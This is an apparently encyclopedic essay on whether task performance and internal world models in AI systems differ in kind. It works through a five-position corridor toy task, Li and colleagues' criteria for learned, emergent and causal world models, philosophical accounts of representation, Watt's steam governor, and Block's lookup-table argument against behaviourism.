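# Task performance and internal world models in artificial systems: whether they differ in kind

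## The question and what a difference in kind would be

An artificial system performs a task when its outputs meet a stated standard on a stated range of inputs. A translation program performs well, for example, if bilingual readers accept most of its sentences. An internal model, or world model, is a structure inside a system that corresponds to part of the world and from which the system, or someone studying it, can derive facts about that part. A chess program that keeps a record of where every piece stands has an internal model of the board. Anyone can measure performance by looking at outputs, but finding a model, or ruling one out, usually takes some knowledge of how the system works.

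Good performance and internal models often occur together, but researchers disagree about whether a good score is enough to infer an internal model in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as claiming that a network trained to predict text "is learning a world model". Others credit the same successes to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

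Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds people applying the term to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of physical motion, and notes that even a bare rule for choosing actions can be read as implicitly containing a model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what the participants were arguing about.

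Some people ask instead whether a system can "build logic", meaning acquire a rule or procedure that applies beyond the cases it learned from. A child who has learned to carry the one can add numbers she has never seen. Such a procedure need not be a model of anything in her surroundings. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes this point against the view that reasoning requires a world model. It argues that mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles run on explicit rules, and that the requirement "conflates the information a system has with the computation it performs". So evidence that a system has a general procedure does not by itself show that it has a model, though in some tasks the procedure works by keeping a model up to date.

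Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks. *Questioning Foundations*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, explains that a network consists of simple processors joined by weighted connections, and that its knowledge of how to turn a stimulus into a response is spread across all the weights. Training sets the weights. A program compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the desired output is the next token, a word or piece of a word, in some existing text. Developers then adjust the trained network further with example answers and with rewards for good ones. Nobody writes rules or a model of the world into the network at any stage, so it acquired any that it has because they reduced the error.

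A system can reduce its error by learning various things, some of them shallow. One is a heuristic, a rule of limited scope that gives right answers on familiar inputs without capturing why they are right. Mitchell describes a network that learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. The malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them, and the network came to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Another network learned to play the video game Breakout with great skill, but its play collapsed when researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels.

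### Craik's models and Tolman's rats

The British psychologist Kenneth Craik stated early and unusually clearly the idea that thinking works by means of models, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He asked how an engineer can know that a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds it. In his account, the engineer translates the external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into a bridge or a prediction about one. Craik thought machines did the same. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations of several frequencies, as the tide does, and so reproduces the height of the water at each moment.

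Craik used "model" to mean any physical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates, so that it works in the same way in the respects that matter for the purpose. Every model breaks down somewhere, because it differs from its original. A printed tide table gives the same heights as Kelvin's machine for the dates it covers, but nothing in it combines oscillations, so it is not a working model of the tide by Craik's definition. He also suggested that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. He credited calculating machines and anti-aircraft predictors with the same basic ability, so he did not think modelling distinguished minds from machines.

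In a famous experiment published in 1930, the American psychologist Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik found evidence that rats can learn a maze without their performance showing it. The rats ran the maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. Until then, the third group made about as many errors as the group that never found food. Within a day or two of finding food, they made about as few as the group that had found it every time. They had evidently learned the layout during the unrewarded runs, and Tolman called this latent learning.

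For ten days, the error counts showed little of what the rats had learned. The experiment doesn't establish whether they had learned a map of the maze or a set of associations between one place and the next. Psychologists and philosophers usually read Tolman's later article on "cognitive maps" (1948) as a founding theory of inner representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts the article by interpreting it through later psychology.

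### A corridor of five positions

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a task small enough to follow by hand. A walker starts at position 1, the left end of a corridor with five positions. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays. Every move is legal except going left from position 1 or right from position 5. The researchers trained networks on sequences of 100 moves, with each move chosen at random from the legal ones. The networks received only the moves, not the positions.

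How hard the task is depends on how it is scored. Vafa and colleagues checked whether the move a network ranked highest was legal, and all five types of network they trained scored 100 per cent. But staying put is legal everywhere, so a device that printed "stay" every time would also have scored 100 per cent. A stricter test is to list all the legal next moves. The correct list is stay and right at position 1, left and stay at position 5, and all three moves at positions 2, 3 and 4. A device that always listed all three would be correct about 69 per cent of the time, since over a long random sequence the walker spends the other 31 per cent at the two ends.

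Three systems might do the stricter job. One is a lookup table, which stores an answer for every input and computes nothing else. With three possible moves at each of 100 steps, it needs up to 3^100 entries, or about 5 × 10^47, for the full-length sequences alone. Excluding those that run into a wall still leaves roughly 3 × 10^43. Nobody could fill in such a table from experience. Vafa and colleagues' training data contained 10 million moves in 100,000 sequences, enough to cover most ten-move openings but almost none of the full-length sequences. A complete table would make no mistakes within 100 moves, but it would have no entries for longer sequences.

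A system could also rely on heuristics about recent moves. Some are always correct. For example, left is legal after a move right, because the walker has just come from there, and a fifth right is illegal after four in a row, because the walker must be at position 5. Suppose the system applies such rules and otherwise lists all three moves as legal. After right, right, right, left, right, right, the walker is at position 5, but it has not made four rights in a row, so the system wrongly lists right. Looking further back helps, because the recent moves determine the walker's position whenever they carry it from one wall to the other. But no fixed number of recent moves is always enough, because a walker can go back and forth between positions 4 and 5 indefinitely, making the same moves as one going back and forth between 2 and 3. Random sequences seldom contain long stretches like this, so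 a large enough set of heuristics could score very well on them.

The third system is a counter. It starts at 1, adds one for each right, subtracts one for each left and does nothing for a stay. It lists left unless the count is 1, and right unless the count is 5. It stores a single number with five possible values and works for sequences of any length. The same number can also be used to answer questions outside the original task, such as how far the walker is from the right-hand wall, or whether two sequences end in the same place.

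The count is a state representation, an internal model of how things are now. If the system also applied its updating rule to moves the walker had not made, the rule would serve as a transition model, which predicts what follows from each state and action. It would still not be a causal model, which also covers changes from outside. The counter can't be used to predict what would happen if somebody moved the right-hand wall. Definitions differ on how much of this a world model must include. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work.

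### Three senses of a difference in kind

Arguments over degree and kind have a long history in the study of animal minds. Charles Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) replied that he was mistaken, arguing that only humans come close to handling relations as systematically as a machine that manipulates symbols by rules. But they summarized the difference as a "discontinuity in the degree" to which humans and animals approximate that ability, which could mean either a gap on one scale or two separate scales. In *The sun always rises*, Burghardt (2008) made a similar complaint, drawing on the philosopher Mortimer Adler to identify at least three meanings of "kind" in such arguments, only one of which challenges Darwin.

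Task performance and internal world models differ in a trivial way, because performance is a result and a model is one possible means to it. The disputed question is whether systems that perform by using a model differ in kind from systems that perform without one. Three senses of "differ in kind" apply to this question, and they can be called separability, mechanism and category.

Performance and models are separable if each can exist without the other. The complete lookup table is evidence that performance can exist without a model. Li and colleagues give a smaller example, a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board from a stored list of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A model could exist without performance in a corridor counter that keeps perfect track of position but, because of a fault, prints its answers at random.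 A network could be in a similar condition if part of its activity encoded the state of the world but its outputs depended only on other parts.

A proof that good enough performance over a wide enough range of inputs requires a model would count against separability. The range matters in the corridor example, where the table can answer correctly without tracking position only because the sequences stop at 100 moves. If sequences could be any length, a finite machine that never errs would need different internal states for different positions, because for any two positions, some further sequence of moves leads to different correct answers. For example, positions 2 and 3 allow the same moves now, but after two moves to the right, the walker can go right again only if it began at 2. Separability is compatible with both properties coming in degrees, and it requires only that such a table be possible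 in principle, even if nobody could build it.

In the mechanism sense, the two ways of performing differ in kind only if they rest on different internal workings. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, examines how neuroscientists argue for such differences. Their model case is H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories of facts and events after surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides, but who could still learn skills. They reason that because damage can disrupt one ability and spare the other, separate mechanisms produce the two abilities, which are therefore two kinds of memory. An analogous finding for a neural network would be that an experimenter could disable a position counter inside it without disrupting its heuristics, and could also disable the heuristics without disrupting the counter.

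Both steps of that reasoning can fail. Craver cites work by David Plaut, who argued that damage can disrupt two categories of memory independently even when a single neural network produces both. Separate mechanisms do not guarantee separate kinds either. Each kidney can fail without the other, but both do the same kind of filtering. Craver requires that the two abilities also differ in what triggers them and what role they play, or in their history. Even then, someone has to decide when two mechanisms count as the same, and Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that this decision always depends partly on convention. Thagard (2022), in *Darwin and the golden rule*, is more hopeful and proposes identifying differences in kind by finding mechanisms with emergent properties, roughly those that a whole has and its parts lack.

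Mixtures and intermediate cases would count against a difference in mechanism. Li and colleagues think many networks may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. The table could also be turned into the counter gradually. If the table is arranged as a tree, with one branch for each possible next move, any two branching points at which the walker stands in the same position can be merged. After enough mergers, only the counter's five points and the moves between them remain. Anyone who claims a sharp boundary between the table and the counter would have to say where in this series it falls, although a gradual series does not prove that the two work alike.

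The category sense concerns which psychological words apply, such as "knows" or "understands". In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) attribute "instrumental knowledge", the ability to do tasks, to language models. They contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" of a person who uses a model of how things are. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box in all ten tries. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it gave the opposite answer in eight of ten tries. One explanation they offer is that the system was comparing the plausibility of the phrases themselves. Two questions to one early model cannot settle much, but they illustrate the contrast. Yildirim and Paul describe instrumental knowledge as a different kind of knowledge, then ask to what degree it can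 incorporate worldly knowledge.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws the line elsewhere, between having any model at all and meaning something. It argues that even a rich world model gets its significance from the people who interpret it, so improving the model brings a system no closer to meaning. On this view, supposing otherwise is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like that of a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Someone with this view can accept every measurement made of the corridor counter and still deny that it knows where the walker is.

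Experiments therefore bear on the category sense only indirectly. One way to argue for a difference in category is to claim that knowing or meaning requires something no internal structure could supply, such as taking part in a practice where others can correct one's mistakes. The opposite view would gain support if psychologists found that human knowledge consists in using models of a kind that a machine could also have. Yildirim and Paul defend part of this view. They hold that a person who knows that the ball on the box is easier to balance knows it at least partly by using a model of how objects move.

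## What makes an internal state a model

A number that records the walker's position in the corridor is about the least that anyone calls a world model. Other models contain more, and Zhu's general notation for agents helps to show what they add. At time t, the world is in a state s_t and the agent takes an action a_t. A transition rule, p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, e), gives the probability of each next state based on the present state, the action and the environment e. The agent might not see the state directly. It receives observations and chooses actions using a policy, a rule that takes in the task and the history of the agent's observations and actions.

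In the corridor, the state is one of five positions, and a state representation contains the current one. A transition model contains the 13 legal pairs of position and move, and the position each pair leads to. A policy may need neither. For example, the rule "Go right until the wall stops you" brings the walker to position 5 from anywhere, though nothing in it corresponds to a position.

A causal model would also give correct answers if the right-hand wall moved, say to position 4. The list of 13 pairs represents the wall only as a missing entry, for right from 5, and provides no way to work out where the new gap should be. A better system would store the corridor's length as a separate number L, with the rule that right is legal when the position is less than L. Resetting L to 4 would then give correct answers for the shortened corridor. In Zhu's notation, the length belongs to the environment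 e. An agent can learn the transition rule for one environment without representing the environmental features that the rule depends on.

Causal models differ in how many changes they cover. Even the plain counter stays correct when somebody lifts the walker from 2 to 4 if they also overwrite the count to match. Li and colleagues regard a causal model as a "world model" in a very strong sense, and their own definition requires much less.

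### Two routes from the world to the model

The definition begins with a world W, which can be anything from a pair of numbers to the people who wrote some text. An observation function α maps the world to data X, and a network computes a function f from X to outputs Y. Researchers choose a place to cut the network, such as the boundary between two layers. The part before the cut, f₁, maps the input to the internal activity Z at the cut, and the part after it, f₂, maps that activity to the output. Applying f₁ and then f₂ gives f, written f = f₂ ∘ f₁.

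The model M is a simplified picture of the world, such as the walker's position with everything else left out. A modelling function φ₁ goes straight from W to M, as when an observer looks into the corridor and notes where the walker stands. A readout g goes from the internal activity Z to M. The activity contains a world model if both routes from W to M give the same result:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Suppose the walker has moved right, right, left and right. An observer who looks into the corridor finds it at 3. The observer can also feed the four moves to the network, stop at the cut and apply g to the activity there. If that also gives 3, and the two methods agree for every other sequence of moves the walker could have made, the network has a model of position at the cut. Real networks seldom match exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation and let the context determine how good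 it must be.

The corridor counter fits this scheme, and so does a single neuron that Li and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Part of the definition | Corridor counter | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| World W | the corridor and the walker's course so far | reviewers, their feelings and their writing |
| Observation α | recording each move | writing and collecting reviews |
| Input X | the list of moves | the text of a review |
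| First part f₁ | adding and subtracting | the network's earlier calculations |
| Internal state Z | the count | the activity of all the neurons |
| Second part f₂ | comparing the count with 1 and 5 | the network's final calculations |
| Output Y | the list of legal moves | the next character |
| Model M | the walker's position | the writer's sentiment |
| Modelling function φ₁ | looking where the walker stands | a person's judgement of the review |
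| Readout g | taking the count as it is | taking the activity of one neuron |

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever reported on a network they had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The training did not include labels showing which reviews were favourable, but the activity of one neuron predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best methods of the time.

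Without some restriction on the functions, every network would have a world model of something. For any g, we could let M be the values it produces and define φ₁ as the result of observing the world, running the network and applying g. The two routes would then agree by definition. A complicated readout g causes a different problem, because it can do the computation itself. If the early layers of a network only kept a copy of the review, a powerful enough g could work out the writer's mood from the copy, and researchers would credit the network with what g did.

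Li and colleagues therefore require φ₁ and g to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher specifies beforehand. The class for g might contain only linear functions, which add up the activities of many neurons with fixed weights, or only functions that return the activity of a single neuron. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁ because nobody has a mathematical description of reviewers and their moods, so Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person can understand and judge, a class they admit is vague.

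### What the input and the output already contain

Even a simple readout can succeed when the network contributes little, because the input may already contain the same information in an equally simple form. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no function of the same simple class can compute M directly from the input X.

Their main example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that appear near it in large bodies of text. One direction in an embedding may correspond to gender and another to the step from a country to its capital, so a program can solve analogies by adding and subtracting the lists. Plain counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough version of these directions, once the counts are reduced to the few dimensions in which they vary most, so the directions are less of a discovery by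 the program than they appear. The developers of GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, published reduced counts of this kind as a baseline, which came very close to the final embeddings. The reduction matters because unreduced counts have so many dimensions that some linear function of them would fit almost any modest set of facts.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear readouts recover places and dates from the activity of language models. Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the models learned this geography in Li and colleagues' sense. The comparison with word counts is inexact, because a language model receives one passage at a time rather than a table of counts for the whole corpus. Still, if counting words can produce a rough map, finding one inside a network is weak evidence that the network does more than count.

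Physical measurements can mislead in the same way. The mathematician Floris Takens studied systems whose state consists of n numbers and changes by a smooth rule. He proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. The state of a swinging pendulum is its angle and its speed, so five successive readings of the angle are generally enough to determine both. A network trained on such readings might appear to have discovered the pendulum's speed when that information was already in its input.

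The condition gives an awkward result when applied to the corridor. With moves coded as +1, −1 and 0, the walker's position is 1 plus the sum of the moves, which is a linear function of the input. If the researcher allows linear readouts, no system counts as having a learned model of position, not even a perfect counter. If the researcher allows only readouts of a single number, the counter passes, because its one stored number gives the position and no single move does. So the condition measures how much a system has transformed its input, and a system can track the world perfectly without transforming it much.

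The output can make a finding trivial too. A network trained to rate the mood of reviews must contain the mood somewhere, since the task requires it. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the output, Y. (Other researchers use the word for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) The counter's model is emergent because the correct list of legal moves is the same at positions 2, 3 and 4, so the list is not enough to determine which of them the walker occupies. A system that registered only whether the walker was at the left wall, at the right wall or somewhere between would have a model, but not an emergent one, because its output would be enough to recover everything in it.

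### Encoded and used

A world model can be both learned and emergent without affecting anything the network does. Suppose the activity at the cut has two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a perfect record of the walker's position, but the later layers take input only from Z₂. A probe, a simple readout that researchers train on a network's activity, would find the position in Z₁ even though the network does not use it. Li and colleagues think this could easily happen in practice, because a linear readout with a great many inputs is flexible enough to pick out a simple fact that the network does not use.

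Researchers test whether a network uses a model by changing its internal state. Radford and his colleagues held the sentiment neuron at a fixed value while the network generated text. Human readers judged the text negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest later questioned the neuron's role in the network's predictions, though Li and colleagues find the pair's results unclear.

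Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" if it determines some varying aspect of the output, as the sentiment neuron determined the tone of the text. They call it "causally complete" if it determines the whole output, as the count does in the corridor. The sentiment neuron is far from causally complete, since the mood of a review does not determine which letter comes next. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT. In general-purpose systems they expect at most local models, which work for some range of situations and explain nothing outside it.

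### What philosophers ask of a representation

Philosophers arrived at similar conditions because they suspected that scientists were calling too many things representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey posed the "job description challenge", which requires anyone who calls an inner state a representation to show how it serves as one inside the system, much as a map or a fuel gauge does for the people who use it. Otherwise the word adds nothing to the explanation. Ramsey argued that many supposed representations fail this challenge, including "receptors", which are states that reliably occur when a particular thing is present. A receptor passes on an effect of that thing, as any reliable link in a causal chain does.

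In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (2015), Paweł Gładziejewski tries to specify what an internal state must do to count as a representation. He begins with structural resemblance, as defined by Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. An inner structure resembles an outer one if at least some of its parts and relations pair off one to one with outer ones, so that whenever two inner parts stand in a relation, their partners stand in the paired relation. In the corridor counter, the number 4 pairs with position 4, and "greater than" pairs with "to the right of".

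The system's success also has to depend on the resemblance. Robert Cummins imagined a driverless car that must get through an S-shaped track. The car has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car advances, a rudder moves along the groove and turns the steering wheel. The car gets through because the groove has the same shape as the track, and if someone altered either shape, the car would crash. In Gładziejewski's terms, the steering wheel is the consumer of the representation, the part whose success depends on the resemblance.

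But a key must also match its lock, and nobody says that a key represents a lock. To exclude such cases, Gładziejewski adds that a representation must be able to guide action without causal contact with the thing it represents. Cummins's car meets this condition only weakly. The track does not act on the groove or the steering wheel, but the groove is useful only while the car is on the track. A car that first ran a miniature of itself through miniature tracks, and chose a groove before setting off, could use its representation away from the real track. A corridor counter can do the same when it runs on moves that the walker has not made, so this condition in effect requires a transition model.

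A representation must also be able to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs in response to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that philosophers usually avoid this result by appealing to function. If evolution or learning preserved the state for its role in detecting flies, a response to a bee is an error. Gładziejewski also requires the system to be able to detect its own errors, typically because an action fails. Suppose the corridor counter has missed a left move, so it reads 5 while the walker is at 4. If the walker then moves right, the count goes to 6, which is impossible, and a counter that checked for impossible values would detect that an error had occurred.

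Millière and Buckner describe a way to test for misrepresentation in a network. When a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether a probe of the model's internal activity classifies the subject as plural. If it does, they can shift the activity towards the singular and see whether the verb becomes singular too. If the verb changes, they have some evidence that the mistake came from a misrepresentation and not from a fault elsewhere.

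If an internal state's function depends on a history of selection, two networks with identical weights could differ in what they represent if one got its weights through training and the other by accident. Li and colleagues' definition avoids this difficulty because it depends only on how a network works now. History also matters for language models because training to predict text seems to select internal states for tracking words rather than the world. Mollo and Millière reply that later training on human preferences also rewards factual accuracy, and so can give some states the function of tracking the world.

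Millière and Buckner require a minimal world model to be a structure-preserving representation on which the system's success depends, a condition they draw partly from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. They think Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of a board game, appears to have one. Some researchers demand more, such as a model that is coherent across its whole domain or one that a system can run offline to compare possible futures.

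### The steam governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. Two arms with metal balls at their ends hang from a vertical spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, partly closing it as they rise and opening it as they fall. If the engine's load drops and the flywheel speeds up, the arms rise, less steam gets through and the engine slows down.

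When the engine runs at a steady speed ω, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical such that cos θ = k/ω², where k is a constant that depends on gravity, the length of the arms and the gearing. If ω² is less than k, the arms hang straight down. If they stand at 60 degrees at the desired speed, they would stand at about 66 degrees at a steady speed 10 per cent higher. While the speed is changing, the arms lag a little behind.

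The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor does all this without representing anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defended the broader idea that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, meaning roughly that their states change together over time, as those of the governor and the engine do. He offered it as an alternative to the view that cognition is computation.

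Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that they rely on one without using the word, because the angle of the arms stands for the speed of the flywheel. The speed of a flywheel cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the linkage could use.

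Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation, and that the lag prevents even a proper correlation. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough. He looks instead at whether some other part uses the state as a stand-in, as the valve mechanism does here. He answers the point about lag by saying that a state that can represent can also misrepresent. He cites Ruth Millikan's view that something can represent even if it has never been right, and gives the example of a radiation detector whose alarms would still represent leaks even if all of them had been false.

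Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the arm angle and the engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to count as representation. But as Bechtel says, a state can stand in for something that it also affects. A thermostat's thermometer, for example, stands in for the temperature of a room that the thermostat helps to heat. Bechtel's replies answer the arguments about correlation and feedback well, but they answer Ramsey less well, because he would classify the arm angle as one more reliable link between a cause and its effect.

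The governor fits the basic definition of Li and colleagues well. Let Z be the arm angle, θ, and M the engine's speed, ω. The readout is ω = √(k / cos θ), which is simple enough, and it matches the engine's actual speed at steady speeds above the minimum. The model is also causal, since holding the arms down would open the valve as if the engine were running slowly. But it is neither learned nor emergent. The input already gives the speed because the spindle turns in proportion to the flywheel, and the output gives it too because the linkage ties the valve to the arms. The governor therefore has only the kind of world model that Li and colleagues set out to exclude as trivial.

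Gładziejewski's conditions give a similar result. Higher arm angles correspond to higher engine speeds, and the governor works only because they do. But the arms are of no use without the engine. If someone disconnected the spindle, the arms would drop and the valve would open fully, and nothing in the governor would detect the fault. Gładziejewski does not claim that each condition is necessary, so these failures do not prove that the governor represents nothing, but they make it very different from clear cases such as maps.

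The governor, then, has at most a state representation of a single quantity. It has no transition model, because nothing in it gives the speed that would follow if the load doubled. Yet it regulates the engine well, which makes it a useful case to set against Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that any good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Bechtel claims only that the governor has a very low-level representation. He grants that many tasks that seem to require richer representations may not, and mentions long-range planning, where the objects in question are absent, as the sort of task for which other philosophers think richer ones are needed.

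### The triviality objection

If a model is anything that corresponds to the world under some mapping, almost anything is a model of almost anything. By O'Brien and Opie's definition, two stones of different weights resemble two positions in the corridor if "heavier than" is paired with "to the right of". If each second on a wall clock is mapped to the walker's recorded position at that second of one particular walk, the clock gives the entire course of that walk without a mistake. Millière and Buckner agree that such correspondences are everywhere and cannot by themselves make a state represent anything.

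Li and colleagues require the two routes to agree for every state of the world, which rules out the clock. If the walker had gone left instead of right, the clock would have shown the same time. All the information about the walk is in the mapping. Any mapping made afterwards to fit a single course of events fails in the same way if the world could have gone differently without changing the supposed model.

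The lookup table from the corridor is a harder case, because it responds to the walker's moves. It uses the list of moves as an address to look up the stored answer. If the address counts as the internal state Z, a linear readout can recover the walker's position from it. The model is also causally complete for every walk in the table, since the stored answers are correct and the correct answer depends only on position. The table fails only the requirement that a model be learned, and with linear readouts the counter fails that requirement too. Allowing only single-number readouts would distinguish the table from the counter, because no single entry in the address gives the position. But it would also exclude a network that spread a good record of the position over a hundred neurons.

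Interventions distinguish the counter from the table better. An experimenter can set the counter's number to 4 without entering any moves, and its next answers will be correct for a walker at position 4. The table has no such number to set. Its address can be changed only to another list of moves, and some lists have no entry. For example, no legal walk begins with left, so the table stores no answer for left, right, right, even though the readout gives position 2 for it. Given the same sequence, the counter goes from 1 to 0, 1 and 2, and then lists all three moves as legal. Li and colleagues recommend testing with internal states that ordinary inputs never produce, because this can show whether the output depends on the modelled fact or only correlates with it on familiar inputs.

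A critic can still object that researchers choose which facts M contains, which readouts count as simple and how close an approximation must be, and that with enough choices they will find some model in any large network. One safeguard, which Li and colleagues take from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to replace the trained part of the network before the cut with a random function and train a new readout on the result. If the new readout does just as well, the original readout's success is little evidence of what the network has computed. Fixing the choices before looking at the network also helps, because they then define a question with a definite answer. Different choices can still give different answers, as they did for the counter and the table, so a claim that a network has a world model is incomplete until someone specifies what the model represents, how to read it and which outputs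 depend on it.

Most of these conditions can be met to different degrees. A readout may be right 70 or 99 per cent of the time, and a model may account for one aspect of the output or all of it.

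## Lookup tables, competence and comprehension

The corridor table answers correctly for every walk of up to 100 moves, but it contains no number for the walker's position that anyone could reset. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table of the same design for conversation. He used it to argue that no amount of sensible behaviour guarantees intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

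The view he attacked grew out of a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts that in 1950 Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, and asked instead whether a computer could do well in an imitation game. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart.

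Human judges are a weak point in this test because simple programs can fool them. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one in the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so it would respond to "My father is afraid of everybody" with a question about the user's father. It also stored remarks containing "my" and returned to them when it found no keyword. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

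Block therefore took the judge out of the test and granted his opponents, for the sake of argument, a definition of a "sensible" reply. He also allowed for intelligent beings who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid, by asking only for the capacity to reply sensibly. The view that remains equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. His argument against it has two premises and two conclusions:

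1. A machine that only looks up stored replies could reply sensibly to anything a judge might type in a test of a given length.
2. Such a machine has no intelligence.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
4. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

He supports the first premise by pointing out that a person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Some of these are conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large team with plenty of time could pick them out and record them, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine repeats the process with the strings that begin with A, B, C. In another version,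 the programmers store a tree with one reply to each possible remark, like the tree for the corridor. The method works for a test of any length, as long as the programmers know the length in advance. It would even work for a robot if its senses have limited resolution, because they could then deliver only finitely many sequences of input in a given time.

On the second premise, Block thinks anyone who knows how the machine works can see that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun before the test began, as a reply to that exact conversation.

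He calls the final conclusion psychologism. It holds that behaviour produced in at least one way is not intelligent, but it does not require intelligent behaviour to be produced in any particular way. If Martians talked, traded and wrote films as we do but processed information quite differently, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### A table too large for the universe

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense (a figure that Block admits is arbitrary) and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree stores only one reply to each remark, which reduces the number to about 10^750 if the two parties take turns, but that is still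 far too many to store.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test a memorizing machine could pass under the extremely generous assumption that it stores one bit in every Planck volume, a space about 10^-35 metres across. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, or about 17 bits a second. Each extra second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store the size of the universe could cover a test of about 37 seconds, and one ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. When he allowed for the time that signals take to cross the store, the limit fell to 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre could cover less than 6 seconds.

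Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents claim to say what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute such a claim. He adds that the machine may be physically possible too, since matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, and then the tapes could fit inside a head.

This is a good reply to a definition, but Turing may not have offered one. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed only the claim that, in the actual world, any machine that does well in the game thinks. A machine that cannot exist is not a counterexample to this claim. Shieber accepts that passing the test does not logically entail intelligence, but argues that the test can show that a machine meets whatever further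 conditions intelligence requires. By his calculation, a machine that has talked sensibly for an hour cannot have done so from a complete table, so the test could show that it meets one of those conditions.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence his machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He denies that the same is true of every machine people build. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, its solutions would be its own, much as a child's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to produce it. The table is more like a man who appears to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, but only because he passes each one's moves on to the other.

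Block says in a note that the lookup-table machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. His position is therefore not quite what the comparison suggests, which is that the table is unintelligent because of where its answers came from.

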